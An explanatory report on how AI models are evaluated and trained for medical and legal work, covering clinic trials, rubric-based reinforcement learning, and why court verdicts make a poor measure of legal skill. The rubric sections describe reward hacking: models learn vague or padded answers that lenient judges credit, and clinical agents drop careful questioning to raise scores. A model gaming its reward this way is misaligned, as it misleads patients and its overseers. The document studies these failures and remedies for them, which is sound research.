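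In *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese benchmark built from online consultations, judge models agreed with physicians about as well as with one another. GPT-5 matched the physicians more closely on faults that lose points (0.92 on a scale similar to kappa) than on content that earns them (0.77). This is possibly because dangerous mistakes are easier to recognise than adequate explanations.

Some clinical work can also be checked automatically. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which an AI agent handles 100 cases in a simulated health-record system. To pass, the agent must leave the record in the right state, which a program checks, and also satisfy a rubric covering its reasoning and notes.

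Scores on open-ended questions are still far below the rough ceiling. HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 questions from clinicians, adjusts scores for length because long answers can otherwise have an advantage. *Cura 1T* (July 2026) reported that a specialised medical model scored 66.2% on this set and 36.8% on the 1,000 hardest conversations in the original HealthBench. The general model it started from, Kimi-K2.6, had scored 50.3% and 22.2%. Kimi-K2.6 lost points mostly by leaving things out, and seldom by writing something the rubric penalised. Newer general models have come out since. In *MedRealMM*, physicians who had time to deliberate still outscored the strongest model, and their answers were also better than the quick replies doctors had given online.

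### AI advice in working clinics

A high grade from physicians is useful only if it is associated with better health for patients. Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested whether it is. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if something looks wrong.

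*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. OpenAI funded the study and helped run it. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had used AI graded the records of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Despite detailed training and worked examples, the physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error (kappas between 0.22 and 0.29).

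Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

The apparent benefit was larger when the researchers had two of OpenAI's models grade the records instead, with GPT-4.1 finding 22% fewer treatment errors and o3 finding 19% fewer. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had already revised their notes to meet another language model's criteria. If so, the grades partly reflect how well the notes matched what a language model rates highly.

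The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial with patient outcomes as its main measure. In the trial, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without the AI tool. The researchers counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an emergency referral or a death. Six Kenyan family physicians also graded the notes from 2,000 visits.

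The grades improved again, with the odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high with AI and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but left out that the decrease appears only after adjustment.

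One possible explanation is that AI improved the notes more than the care. The software let officers copy its suggestions into the notes, which the physicians then graded. More concrete measures, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, showed no clear improvement, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. Officers also fully followed the advice from only about 20% of the red alerts that the panel reviewed, although the panel considered more than 90% of that advice at least mostly safe and appropriate.

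The other explanation is that the trial was too small. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The team considered extending the trial to look for a reduction in deaths and hospital admissions, but decided this was impractical.

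## Training medical models against doctors' checklists

Teachers have long marked essays against rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI researchers adopted them, first to grade language models and then to train them. Medicine was an obvious place to try this because a judge model can apply HealthBench's criteria about as consistently as another physician would.

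### Turning a checklist into a reward

Physicians or a language model first write a list of weighted criteria for each question. The model in training then drafts several answers, often 16, without seeing the list. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met for each draft. A formula turns each draft's marks into a score between 0 and 1, and training makes the drafts that score above the group's average more likely, as it did with the bug fixes.

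Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula for the score:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Criteria with positive weights describe what the answer should contain, and those with negative weights describe faults it should avoid. An answer earns the points for a negative criterion by avoiding the fault.

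Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to take for a sore knee, and the rubric has three criteria:

- Warns against ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding (5 points).
- Gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol (3 points).
- Suggests stopping warfarin (−4 points).

One draft warns against ibuprofen, recommends paracetamol without giving a dose, and leaves the warfarin alone. It scores (5 + 0 + 4)/12 = 0.75. (Scored in HealthBench's way, it would get 5 of 8 points.)

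Another draft is the same except for one added sentence: "Be careful not to take too much paracetamol." That isn't a dose, but a lenient judge may accept it, which raises the score to 12/12 = 1.0. If three drafts score 0.75 and this one scores 1.0, the average is about 0.81, so training makes the vague sentence more likely. An accurate judge would have scored all four drafts the same, and the model would have learned nothing from them. Under the lenient judge, a draft that gave the actual dose would also score 1.0, so the reward doesn't favour the dose over the vague warning.

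### What rubrics add

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the company Scale AI ran an early test of the method in medicine. They collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and had GPT-4o turn each reference answer into a rubric. The rubrics contained about 155,000 criteria, roughly three times as many as physicians had written for HealthBench. The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, using GPT-4o-mini to judge its answers.

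One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer is about 150 units in the first four hours, out of a calculated 780 for full correction, because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units, and 4 for explaining why the first dose is partial. It gives fewer points for showing the calculation, using the patient's data and interpreting one of the test results, and deducts 1 point for ignoring the risk of overcorrection.

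Models trained with the best version of the method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained with a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up separate marks. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

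In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| How the model learned | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
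| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models can apparently write rubrics as useful for training as physicians' rubrics if they have a good reference answer to work from. Without one, the score drops by about four points, so much of the expertise seems to come from the reference answer.

Imitation came last, but the comparison is biased towards RL, because HealthBench grades answers with the same kind of checklist used to train the RL models. How well imitation works also depends on which answers the model copies. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained to copy example answers from a public dataset scored 35.1% on HealthBench, while the same model trained by RL with rubrics scored 31.9%.

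When Gunjal and colleagues left out all the criteria that describe mistakes, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that these criteria were poor, since whoever writes them has to guess how an answer will go wrong.

### When the judge is too lenient

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, studied what happens when the judge makes mistakes. They trained a version of the same small model on 12,519 medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They did the same with science questions. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the marks but did not influence the training.

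Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the model's apparent improvements, meaning the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. They counted a mark as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. In medicine, the share of new marks that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise.

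The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all these models with medical experts' verdicts on a separate set of answers, using a scale where 1 is perfect. The panel members scored 0.80 to 0.81, GPT-OSS-120B (the strong judge) 0.80, and GPT-4o-mini (the weak judge) 0.76. The weak judge looks only slightly worse than the others on ordinary answers, but training widens the gap because it rewards the model for answers that the judge overrates. Across medicine and science, the weak judge wrongly accepted about three times as many criteria as the strong one on the model's answers before this round of RL, and about seven times as many over the course of training. A developer who tests a judge only on ordinary answers will therefore overestimate how reliable its rewards are during training.

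On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. Even the weak judge improved the score overall, but to keep the full gain the developer would have had to know when to stop, and could not have learned this from the training reward, which kept rising almost to the end.

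The researchers found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They had the model write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how much less likely the same model was to write those answers without the criteria. In the medical run with the weak judge, this gap was smallest at step 250, when the panel's score peaked.

In the same test, the untrained model scored about 0.25 with the panel when it saw only the question, and 0.75 when it also saw the criteria. Training with the weak judge never raised its score above 0.38. Some criteria, such as "recommends about 150 units", reveal the answer, but it seems the model could already write much of what the rubrics required and mainly didn't know what the requirements would be.

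Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as one warning when the criterion asked for two.
- In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a claim without the reason that the criterion also asked for.
- In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

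The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, which suggests that a better judge makes fewer errors but not different ones.

A judge that is given the correct diagnosis can also be too generous. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models in training learned to add rare diseases to every case and to give diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. The researchers added a penalty based on the diagnoses doctors had considered and rejected in each case, because a diagnosis that also fits most of those is too vague to be useful.

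### Higher marks for worse answers

Even a perfectly accurate judge would not solve the whole problem, because the rubric may leave out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the model trained under the strong judge with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when not given it.

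The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by about a point.

These ratings come from language models and depend heavily on the instructions. The panel was instructed to count false claims and to mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong, which is close to what the training produces. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, later gave the judge two sets of instructions, one of which Mahmoud and colleagues had used. For one of their trained models, the share of questions on which it beat the untrained model went from 21% to 89% when the instructions changed. The reversal was also much milder on HealthBench's own questions, where the panel preferred the untrained model in only about 57%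 of the comparisons that produced a winner.

Stronger evidence comes from physician-written criteria that were not used in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes an experiment with another small model, Qwen3-4B. RL with rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria, which test whether an answer makes the right decision for the particular person. A language model again did the marking, but this time it applied physicians' criteria for both scores.

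When someone wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters, about four pages, and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that advice to seek care not be buried in a long reply. In another answer, the model did not say to call an ambulance until more than 2,000 characters in. A grader applying the rubric strictly could mark such advice as present, even though a frightened parent might stop reading before reaching it.

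### Why a checklist rewards length

Mahmoud and colleagues classified almost 13,000 criteria from the training rubrics by what they reward. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward correctness or the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. On HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the split was less extreme, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

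The imbalance is hard to avoid. An expert can list the ten things a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might be misleading, padded or subtly false. An extra sentence may meet another criterion, while a mistake in it usually doesn't lower the score because no criterion covers it. Longer drafts score higher on average, so training makes them more common.

In the strong judge's run, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of "presence" criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "absence" criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, which fit almost any question, improved the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific medical claims, which require medical knowledge and made up half the total weight, improved only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

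Meeting more "presence" criteria went along with more false claims, but not with a higher proportion of false claims. The answers seem to have contained more mistakes mainly because they made more claims overall. The number of mistakes still matters, because a patient may act on any one of them.

A second weakness is that the points are added together, so an answer can make up for a dangerous error with points earned elsewhere. In the bicarbonate example, an answer that did the arithmetic and then dangerously recommended all 780 units at once would lose the points for the dose, the explanation and the risk warning, but could still earn up to 13 of the 23 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage to this kind of compensation.

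The researchers tested the idea before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording could change it. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test made almost no difference. Anyone could have predicted roughly what the model would learn by running this check on the rubric.

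### Better ways to add up the marks

If compensation is at fault, changing how the marks combine should help, even if the criteria stay the same. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a test in which the researchers sorted each question's criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The trained model then scored 34.9 on the consensus criteria instead of 26.0. Adding a disqualifying fault to each group, such as delaying urgent care, raised the score to 36.8. Having the judge read the whole list and give one rating, as in the best version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, worked about as well, with a score of 36.7.

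All of these scores are still far below the untrained model's 54.1, so the adding up explains perhaps a third of the loss. Limiting the length alone made answers 42% shorter but did not help. The score was 27.1, which suggests that the model kept the same habits in its shorter answers.

Ryu and colleagues tackled the padding directly. They point out that a standard rubric score measures only recall, the share of the desired content that an answer covers. They added a measure of precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary. A sentence counts as necessary if it helps to meet a criterion, and sentences that repeat the same point have to share the credit for it. In its simplest form, the reward combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ like this:

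$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, while one with recall and precision both at 0.6 scores 0.6. Padding therefore lowers the reward even when it meets another criterion.

With the standard reward, answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and a judge without the rubric preferred them to the untrained model's answers on 3.1% of the test questions. With the combined reward, answers averaged 3,533 characters and won 68.0% of the time, or 74.1% on HealthBench, while recall was only about three points lower. Adding two general criteria to the checklist, one for correctness and one for necessity, gave a win rate of only 4.3%, probably because one mark for the whole answer gives no credit for removing a single bad sentence.

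The judge's instructions in this test cover much the same qualities as the new reward, so some of the gain may come from the closer match between training and test. The researchers also tried a simpler method, dropping the checklist score and rewarding the model whenever a judge preferred its answer to the untrained model's. The resulting model came close, winning 65.4% of the time, although its answers covered less of the rubric.

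### Making the judge look for evidence

None of these changes help if the judge gives credit for content that isn't there. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this vacuous credit in *MetaRubric*. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

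To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that justified the credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%, so the problem isn't confined to older judges. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the deleted content in some answers, but it would have had to do so very often to explain these figures.

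In their remedy, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. In the stent example, the second score should be close to zero whatever the judge thinks of the answer overall. As training goes on, the method also rewrites vague criteria, for instance changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing.

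As a further check, a small separate model reads only the answer and tries to solve multiple-choice questions about the case. If it can't, the answer probably left out important facts.

Compared with ordinary rubric training, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of yes-no-maybe questions about medical research, by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points for three small models. On the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest questions, the gains were 2.5 to 3.2 points. These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because other recent RL algorithms, which left the rubrics unchanged, came within two points of it on PubMedQA, and one beat it on HealthBench for one of the models. Removing the evidence checks lowered the HealthBench score by only 1.2 points, while freezing the wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Fan and Yoon trained each model only once, so chance could account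 for some of the smaller differences.

Other researchers try to rely less on the judge or make its errors harder to exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a program check every criterion it can, such as a number or a date, and use a judge only for the rest. An answer that clearly fails an essential criterion gets no reward. They tested this on questions about images, not on medicine. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random during training so that the model can't rely on exploiting any one of them.

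### Rewarding the steps of a consultation

So far the model has answered each question in a single response. In a consultation, a doctor also has to decide what to ask and when to stop asking. A reward for the final decision doesn't show which questions helped.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) studied this with simulated patients. In each case, an agent based on the small medical model MedGemma-4B could ask about symptoms and test results one at a time, then had to choose an action such as routine follow-up or emergency treatment. Each action had a value that depended on the patient's hidden condition, and each question lowered the score by 0.03. An agent that asked three questions and then chose an action worth 0.90 would score 0.90 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.81. Because Murphy and Saenz had built the simulated patients, they could calculate the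 best strategy exactly.

Rewarding only the outcome raised the agent's average score on patients with chest or abdominal pain from 0.251 to 0.285. But the agent asked 1.8 questions per patient instead of 2.5, when the best strategy requires nearly four, and its score on high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The test contained only two such patients, so the drop illustrates the problem more than it measures it, but the cause is clear. Most patients are not emergencies, and skipping a question saves a little on each of them.

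Murphy and Saenz then added credit for each question that reduced the uncertainty about the patient's condition:

$$R=U-0.03\,n+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(H_{t-1}-H_t\big)$$

Here $U$ is the value of the final action, $n$ is the number of questions, $\lambda$ sets how much the credit counts, and $H_t$ is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the patient's condition still is after $t$ answers. The researchers used the credit only in training, not in the test scores.

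The average score rose to 0.313. With the extra credit, 67% of the 35 moderate-risk patients had at least one attempt out of 12 that came close to the best possible score, compared with 38% without it. The agent still asked only 2.1 questions on average, so it had mostly learned to choose better questions.

The right amount of credit depends on the task. In a second simulation, about the dose of a blood thinner, a useful question reduced the entropy by about 0.33. With $\lambda=0.1$, the question received a credit of 0.033, just enough to offset the penalty for asking it, and the agent asked about as many questions as the best strategy would. With $\lambda=0.2$, the credit was twice the penalty, even when the answer couldn't affect the decision. The agent then asked 4.1 questions when 2.8 would have been best, and its score fell.

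In a third simulation, about repeat prescriptions, Murphy and Saenz first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the agent careful questioning. RL then raised its average score from 0.318 to above 0.41, with or without the extra credit, by cutting questions. On the seven high-risk patients, the score dropped from 0.195 to below 0.05. Fine-tuning had taught the agent a safer habit, but RL removed most of it because asking more questions lowered the score too much on ordinary patients.

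RL also can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries. When the researchers removed every high-risk case from the examples used for fine-tuning, the agent never chose emergency treatment in testing, so RL had no such choices to reward. The extra credit would be hard to use with real patients, because it requires knowing how much each answer should change the probability of each condition. Murphy and Saenz could calculate this only because they had invented the patients.

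## Legal work and the limits of winning as a measure

Winning at trial is a limited measure of legal work, though it seems to give law the clear score that medicine lacks. Most legal work never leads to a verdict, and verdicts depend on much besides the lawyers.

Three aspects of legal work need different checks. Anyone with a legal database can look up whether a court decision exists and what it says. Other lawyers can judge the craft of a brief or a contract clause. Clients pay for results, such as a verdict, a settlement or a contract that holds up ten years later, but these are the hardest to attribute to the lawyer's work.

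### What anyone can look up

In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The other side's lawyers had looked for the cases and could not find them. Invented citations are among the easiest legal errors to catch. It is harder to catch a real decision that doesn't support the point it is cited for, or one that a later court has overruled, because somebody has to read it and understand the argument.

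A program could check whether citations exist, and developers could use the result as a verifiable reward in RL. On its own, this reward would be weak, because a model could earn it by citing very few cases or by citing real ones irrelevant to the dispute.

Web search doesn't always improve a model's advice either. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) gave five models web search for the 250 hardest legal questions in *PRBench*, Scale AI's benchmark of professional questions. The score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 35% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast Reasoning gained about as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 30% to 26%, and the other two models barely changed. The researchers found that the models that did worse relied too heavily on search results instead of giving a coherent answer. Each result comes from a single run, and the questions were designed to be answerable without search.

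### Which cases reach a verdict

The standard account of why some disputes go to trial is Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (working paper 1982, published 1984). They argued that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, because the parties choose which ones to settle.

Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the model. A case goes to trial if

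$$P_p-P_d>\frac{C-S}{J}$$

Here $P_p$ is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and $P_d$ is the defendant's estimate of the same chance. $J$ is the sum at stake, $C$ is the two sides' combined cost of going to trial, and $S$ is their combined cost of settling.

Suppose the sum at stake is $100,000, and each side would spend $15,000 on a trial or $2,500 on a settlement. The right-hand side is then 25,000/100,000, so the estimates have to differ by more than 25 percentage points.

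In a close case, the plaintiff might think the facts fall exactly on the line between winning and losing, and so see a 50% chance of winning. The defendant reads the facts somewhat more favourably to its own side and puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. The plaintiff won't settle for less than $37,500 and the defendant won't pay more than $28,500, so they go to trial. In a case where the evidence strongly favours the plaintiff, the same difference in how they read the facts might produce estimates of 99.9% and 97.7%. Those are only about two points apart, so the parties settle.

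The model therefore predicts that most trials are close cases. If the two sides have equal amounts at stake, the plaintiffs' share of victories approaches 50% as both sides' predictions become more accurate, whatever the legal standard. This would make trial records a poor guide to skill. Both sides would allow for a brilliant lawyer in their estimates, so the lawyer's clients would get better settlements, but the cases that went to trial would still be close.

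According to Klerman and Lee, the 50% prediction has had only modest support. An estimated two-thirds of American cases settle, and outside the United States the rate is often 20% or lower. Priest and Klein put the American rate at about 99% because only about 1% of cases went to trial, but judges decide many of the rest on written motions. Klerman and Lee also reject the stronger claim that nobody can learn anything from win rates.

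The basic point about selection has held up much better. In one study of medical malpractice claims, experts reviewed the files of settled and tried cases. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims that did not. A lawyer who settled the strong claims and tried the weak ones would serve clients well but have a poor record in court. At least one study is an exception. It found that settlements in New York City cases were nearly identical to the expected value of trial awards.

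Win rates also change for reasons no individual lawyer controls. Plaintiffs won almost 70% of decided cases in American federal courts in 1985 and just over 30% in 1995. The legal scholars Lahav and Siegelman attributed perhaps 60% of the fall to changes in the kinds of cases people brought, and could not explain the rest. A plaintiffs' lawyer whose win rate halved over that decade may have been just as skilled at the end of it.

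### What a lawyer adds

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by assigning lawyers at random, but few have managed to do so. For *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) persuaded the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where supervised law students represent poor clients, to choose at random which people to offer help. These people were in disputes over unemployment benefits that an administrative judge would settle at a short hearing.

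Of the 207 claimants, 78 received an offer. Those 78 won 76% of the time, and the others won 72%. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a 6-point loss to a 16-point gain. Reliably detecting a real difference of the size observed would take about 1,360 claimants in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for two practitioners.

The delay was easier to detect. Cases took an average of 53.1 days with an offer and 37.3 days without one. Roughly a third of the clients had been wrongly refused benefits and would eventually have won, so the offer probably made many of them wait longer for their money. As far as Greiner and Pattanayak knew, nobody had previously suspected that an offer of a lawyer could leave a client worse off.

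They considered the students' work excellent and warn against judging it by this result. The people who called the bureau may have been unusually able to represent themselves. The judges may have been good at helping claimants who had no lawyer, or the issues may have been simple. Some claimants without an offer may also have found a lawyer elsewhere. In each of these cases, excellent work would hardly change the result.

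A second trial, reported in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012), compared two levels of help for people facing eviction in 184 Massachusetts cases. Most cases went to a specialised Housing Court if they reached litigation. Everyone first received a class or a meeting about the eviction process. One group was then offered a lawyer for the whole case, while the other got a lawyer only for negotiations on the day of a hearing. The first group received an average of about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time and the second about 1.7 hours, but the researchers found no significant difference in who kept their home, how much money changed hands, or anything else they measured. With so few cases, they could have detected only a large effect.

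A companion trial in a Massachusetts District Court did find a large effect. About two-thirds of the occupants offered full representation by a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those offered limited help.

The type of court may explain part of the contrast. In the Housing Court trial, only 7 of the 137 cases that reached litigation involved a hearing of evidence, and the parties resolved nearly all the others by agreement. That left few chances for a full lawyer to do what a lawyer for the day can't. Greiner and colleagues describe a similar contrast in a much older experiment with young people accused of crimes. In one court, the offer of a lawyer cut the share found delinquent from 56% to 40%. In another it made no visible difference, apparently because the judge ran informal proceedings and discouraged lawyers from asserting their clients' rights.

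All this would make court results hard to use as an RL reward. The same argument could receive a high score in one court and nothing in another, and a model couldn't try the same case again before the same judge. Simulated courts would allow repetition, but the reward would depend on how well the simulation predicts real judges.

### How well lawyers predict their own cases

If lawyers learned much from the results of their cases, experienced lawyers should be good at forecasting them. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 481 American lawyers who each had a case due for trial. Each lawyer stated the minimum result they would count as a win and estimated the chance of achieving it. After the case ended, the researchers compared the outcome with the stated goal.

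The lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of success on average, and 57% succeeded. Their forecasts were much less accurate at the extremes. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower estimated about 27% on average, but nearly half of them reached their goal. Those who felt most certain of success were the most overconfident. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no better at forecasting than their juniors.

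Among the civil lawyers, those representing plaintiffs were the most overconfident. They expected to reach their goal 65% of the time and did so 52% of the time, while defendants' lawyers also expected 65% and managed 63%. Together, the two sides were too optimistic by about 16 points. In the example above, the parties went to trial if their estimates differed by more than 25 points, so optimism of this size could send many cases to trial. The comparison is rough because the plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers were working on different cases and set their own goals.

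The researchers also asked some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail before giving an estimate. The average estimate was 64.3% either way, and 18 lawyers declined to name any reasons. When lawyers did give reasons, the first was the facts of the case 38% of the time, the judge or jury 25% of the time, and the skill or preparation of either side's lawyer only 3% of the time. The lawyers may be right that skill matters less than the facts, or they may prefer not to mention their own weaknesses.

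The follow-up calls suggest why experience didn't help. About 66% of the lawyers said they had achieved their minimum goal, but only 57% had. Of the 208 who had missed it, two-thirds were pleased with the outcome. Some may have had good reason, for instance if they got a decent settlement despite new damaging evidence. But a lawyer who forgets the original goal can't learn much from having missed it. Although every case had an outcome, the lawyers didn't get the rapid and unequivocal feedback that is Kahneman and Klein's second condition for skilled intuition.

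The study's sample leans towards cases that ended on time, because 331 of the 859 lawyers who made a forecast dropped out when their trials were postponed. Spamann (2024) reports another objection to such studies, that lawyers choose which side to work for, so the ones who believe in a case may be the ones who take it. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning students to one side of a dispute. Those students also tended to overestimate their side's case, and their negotiations broke down as a result.

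Judges can be overconfident too. *Optimistic Overconfidence* cites a finding that nearly 90% of magistrate judges, who handle much of the routine work of the federal courts, believe that higher courts overturn their decisions less often than those of most of their peers. That can be true of at most about half of them.

### What other lawyers think of the work

Junior lawyers learn largely from senior ones. *The training crisis* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 2026) gives the example of a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from a contract when something beyond its control, such as a flood, prevents it from performing. A lawyer needs to have drafted hundreds of clauses, and had a senior partner criticize them harshly, to know whether one suits a particular deal. The event that would test the clause may never happen, so the partner's opinion is often the only feedback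 the lawyer gets.

A lawyer's opinion is a better standard if other lawyers share it, and PRBench offers some evidence on this. It contains 1,100 tasks in law and finance with 19,356 criteria, written by 182 professionals. People with law degrees wrote the 500 legal tasks, drawing on questions that they or their clients had asked. Some concern points of law, such as whether a state's overtime rules cover remote staff. Others call for strategy, such as whether to settle or which court to file in. Each task has a rubric with 10 to 30 weighted criteria.

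Akyürek and colleagues report two figures for agreement. The higher but less informative one is that independent experts who reviewed the finished criteria endorsed 93.9% of them. Like the similar figure for JHealthBench-L, this suggests that the criteria are sensible, but not that two experts would judge an answer alike.

Two experts separately marked two models' answers to 101 tasks in law and finance. Scale AI's *PRBench Legal*, the benchmark's public ranking, reports that they agreed 79.6% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.589.

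Physicians marking HealthBench answers agreed almost as often, but their kappa was much lower because they marked most criteria as met and would often have agreed by chance. Judging by the figures, the PRBench experts marked roughly half the criteria as met, which leaves less room for chance agreement. The higher kappa doesn't prove that lawyers have more of a shared standard than doctors, because PRBench's criteria had to be ones that most readers would apply in the same way. It is easier to agree on whether an answer mentions a deadline than on whether its strategy is wise.

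By the same rough calculation as for HealthBench, an answer that satisfied one expert on every criterion would satisfy another on about 80% of them. The best models are still well below that. In late 2025 the top score was 50% on all the legal tasks and 37% on the hardest half. Scale AI's ranking now includes much newer models, and its scores appear to cover all 500 legal tasks:

| Model | Legal score |
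|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 49.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.1% |

The order is strange because GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger model than GPT-5 Pro in general, scores almost seven points lower, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores almost ten points below its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The newer models probably don't know less law. Fable 5.2 ran at a lower effort setting than Fable 5.1, which may explain part of that gap. Newer models may also give more selective answers, which meet fewer criteria. The judge model, o4-mini, is also much older than most of the models it grades, although in 2025 it matched the experts about as well as they matched each other.

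Among the models tested in 2025, the three that wrote the longest answers used nearly twice as many words as the best ones and scored lower, so length alone doesn't explain high scores. The models were generally better at following instructions and giving practical advice than at getting the law right, and they often reached a correct conclusion through incomplete reasoning. A lawyer reviewing such an answer would have to fill in the missing steps before relying on it.

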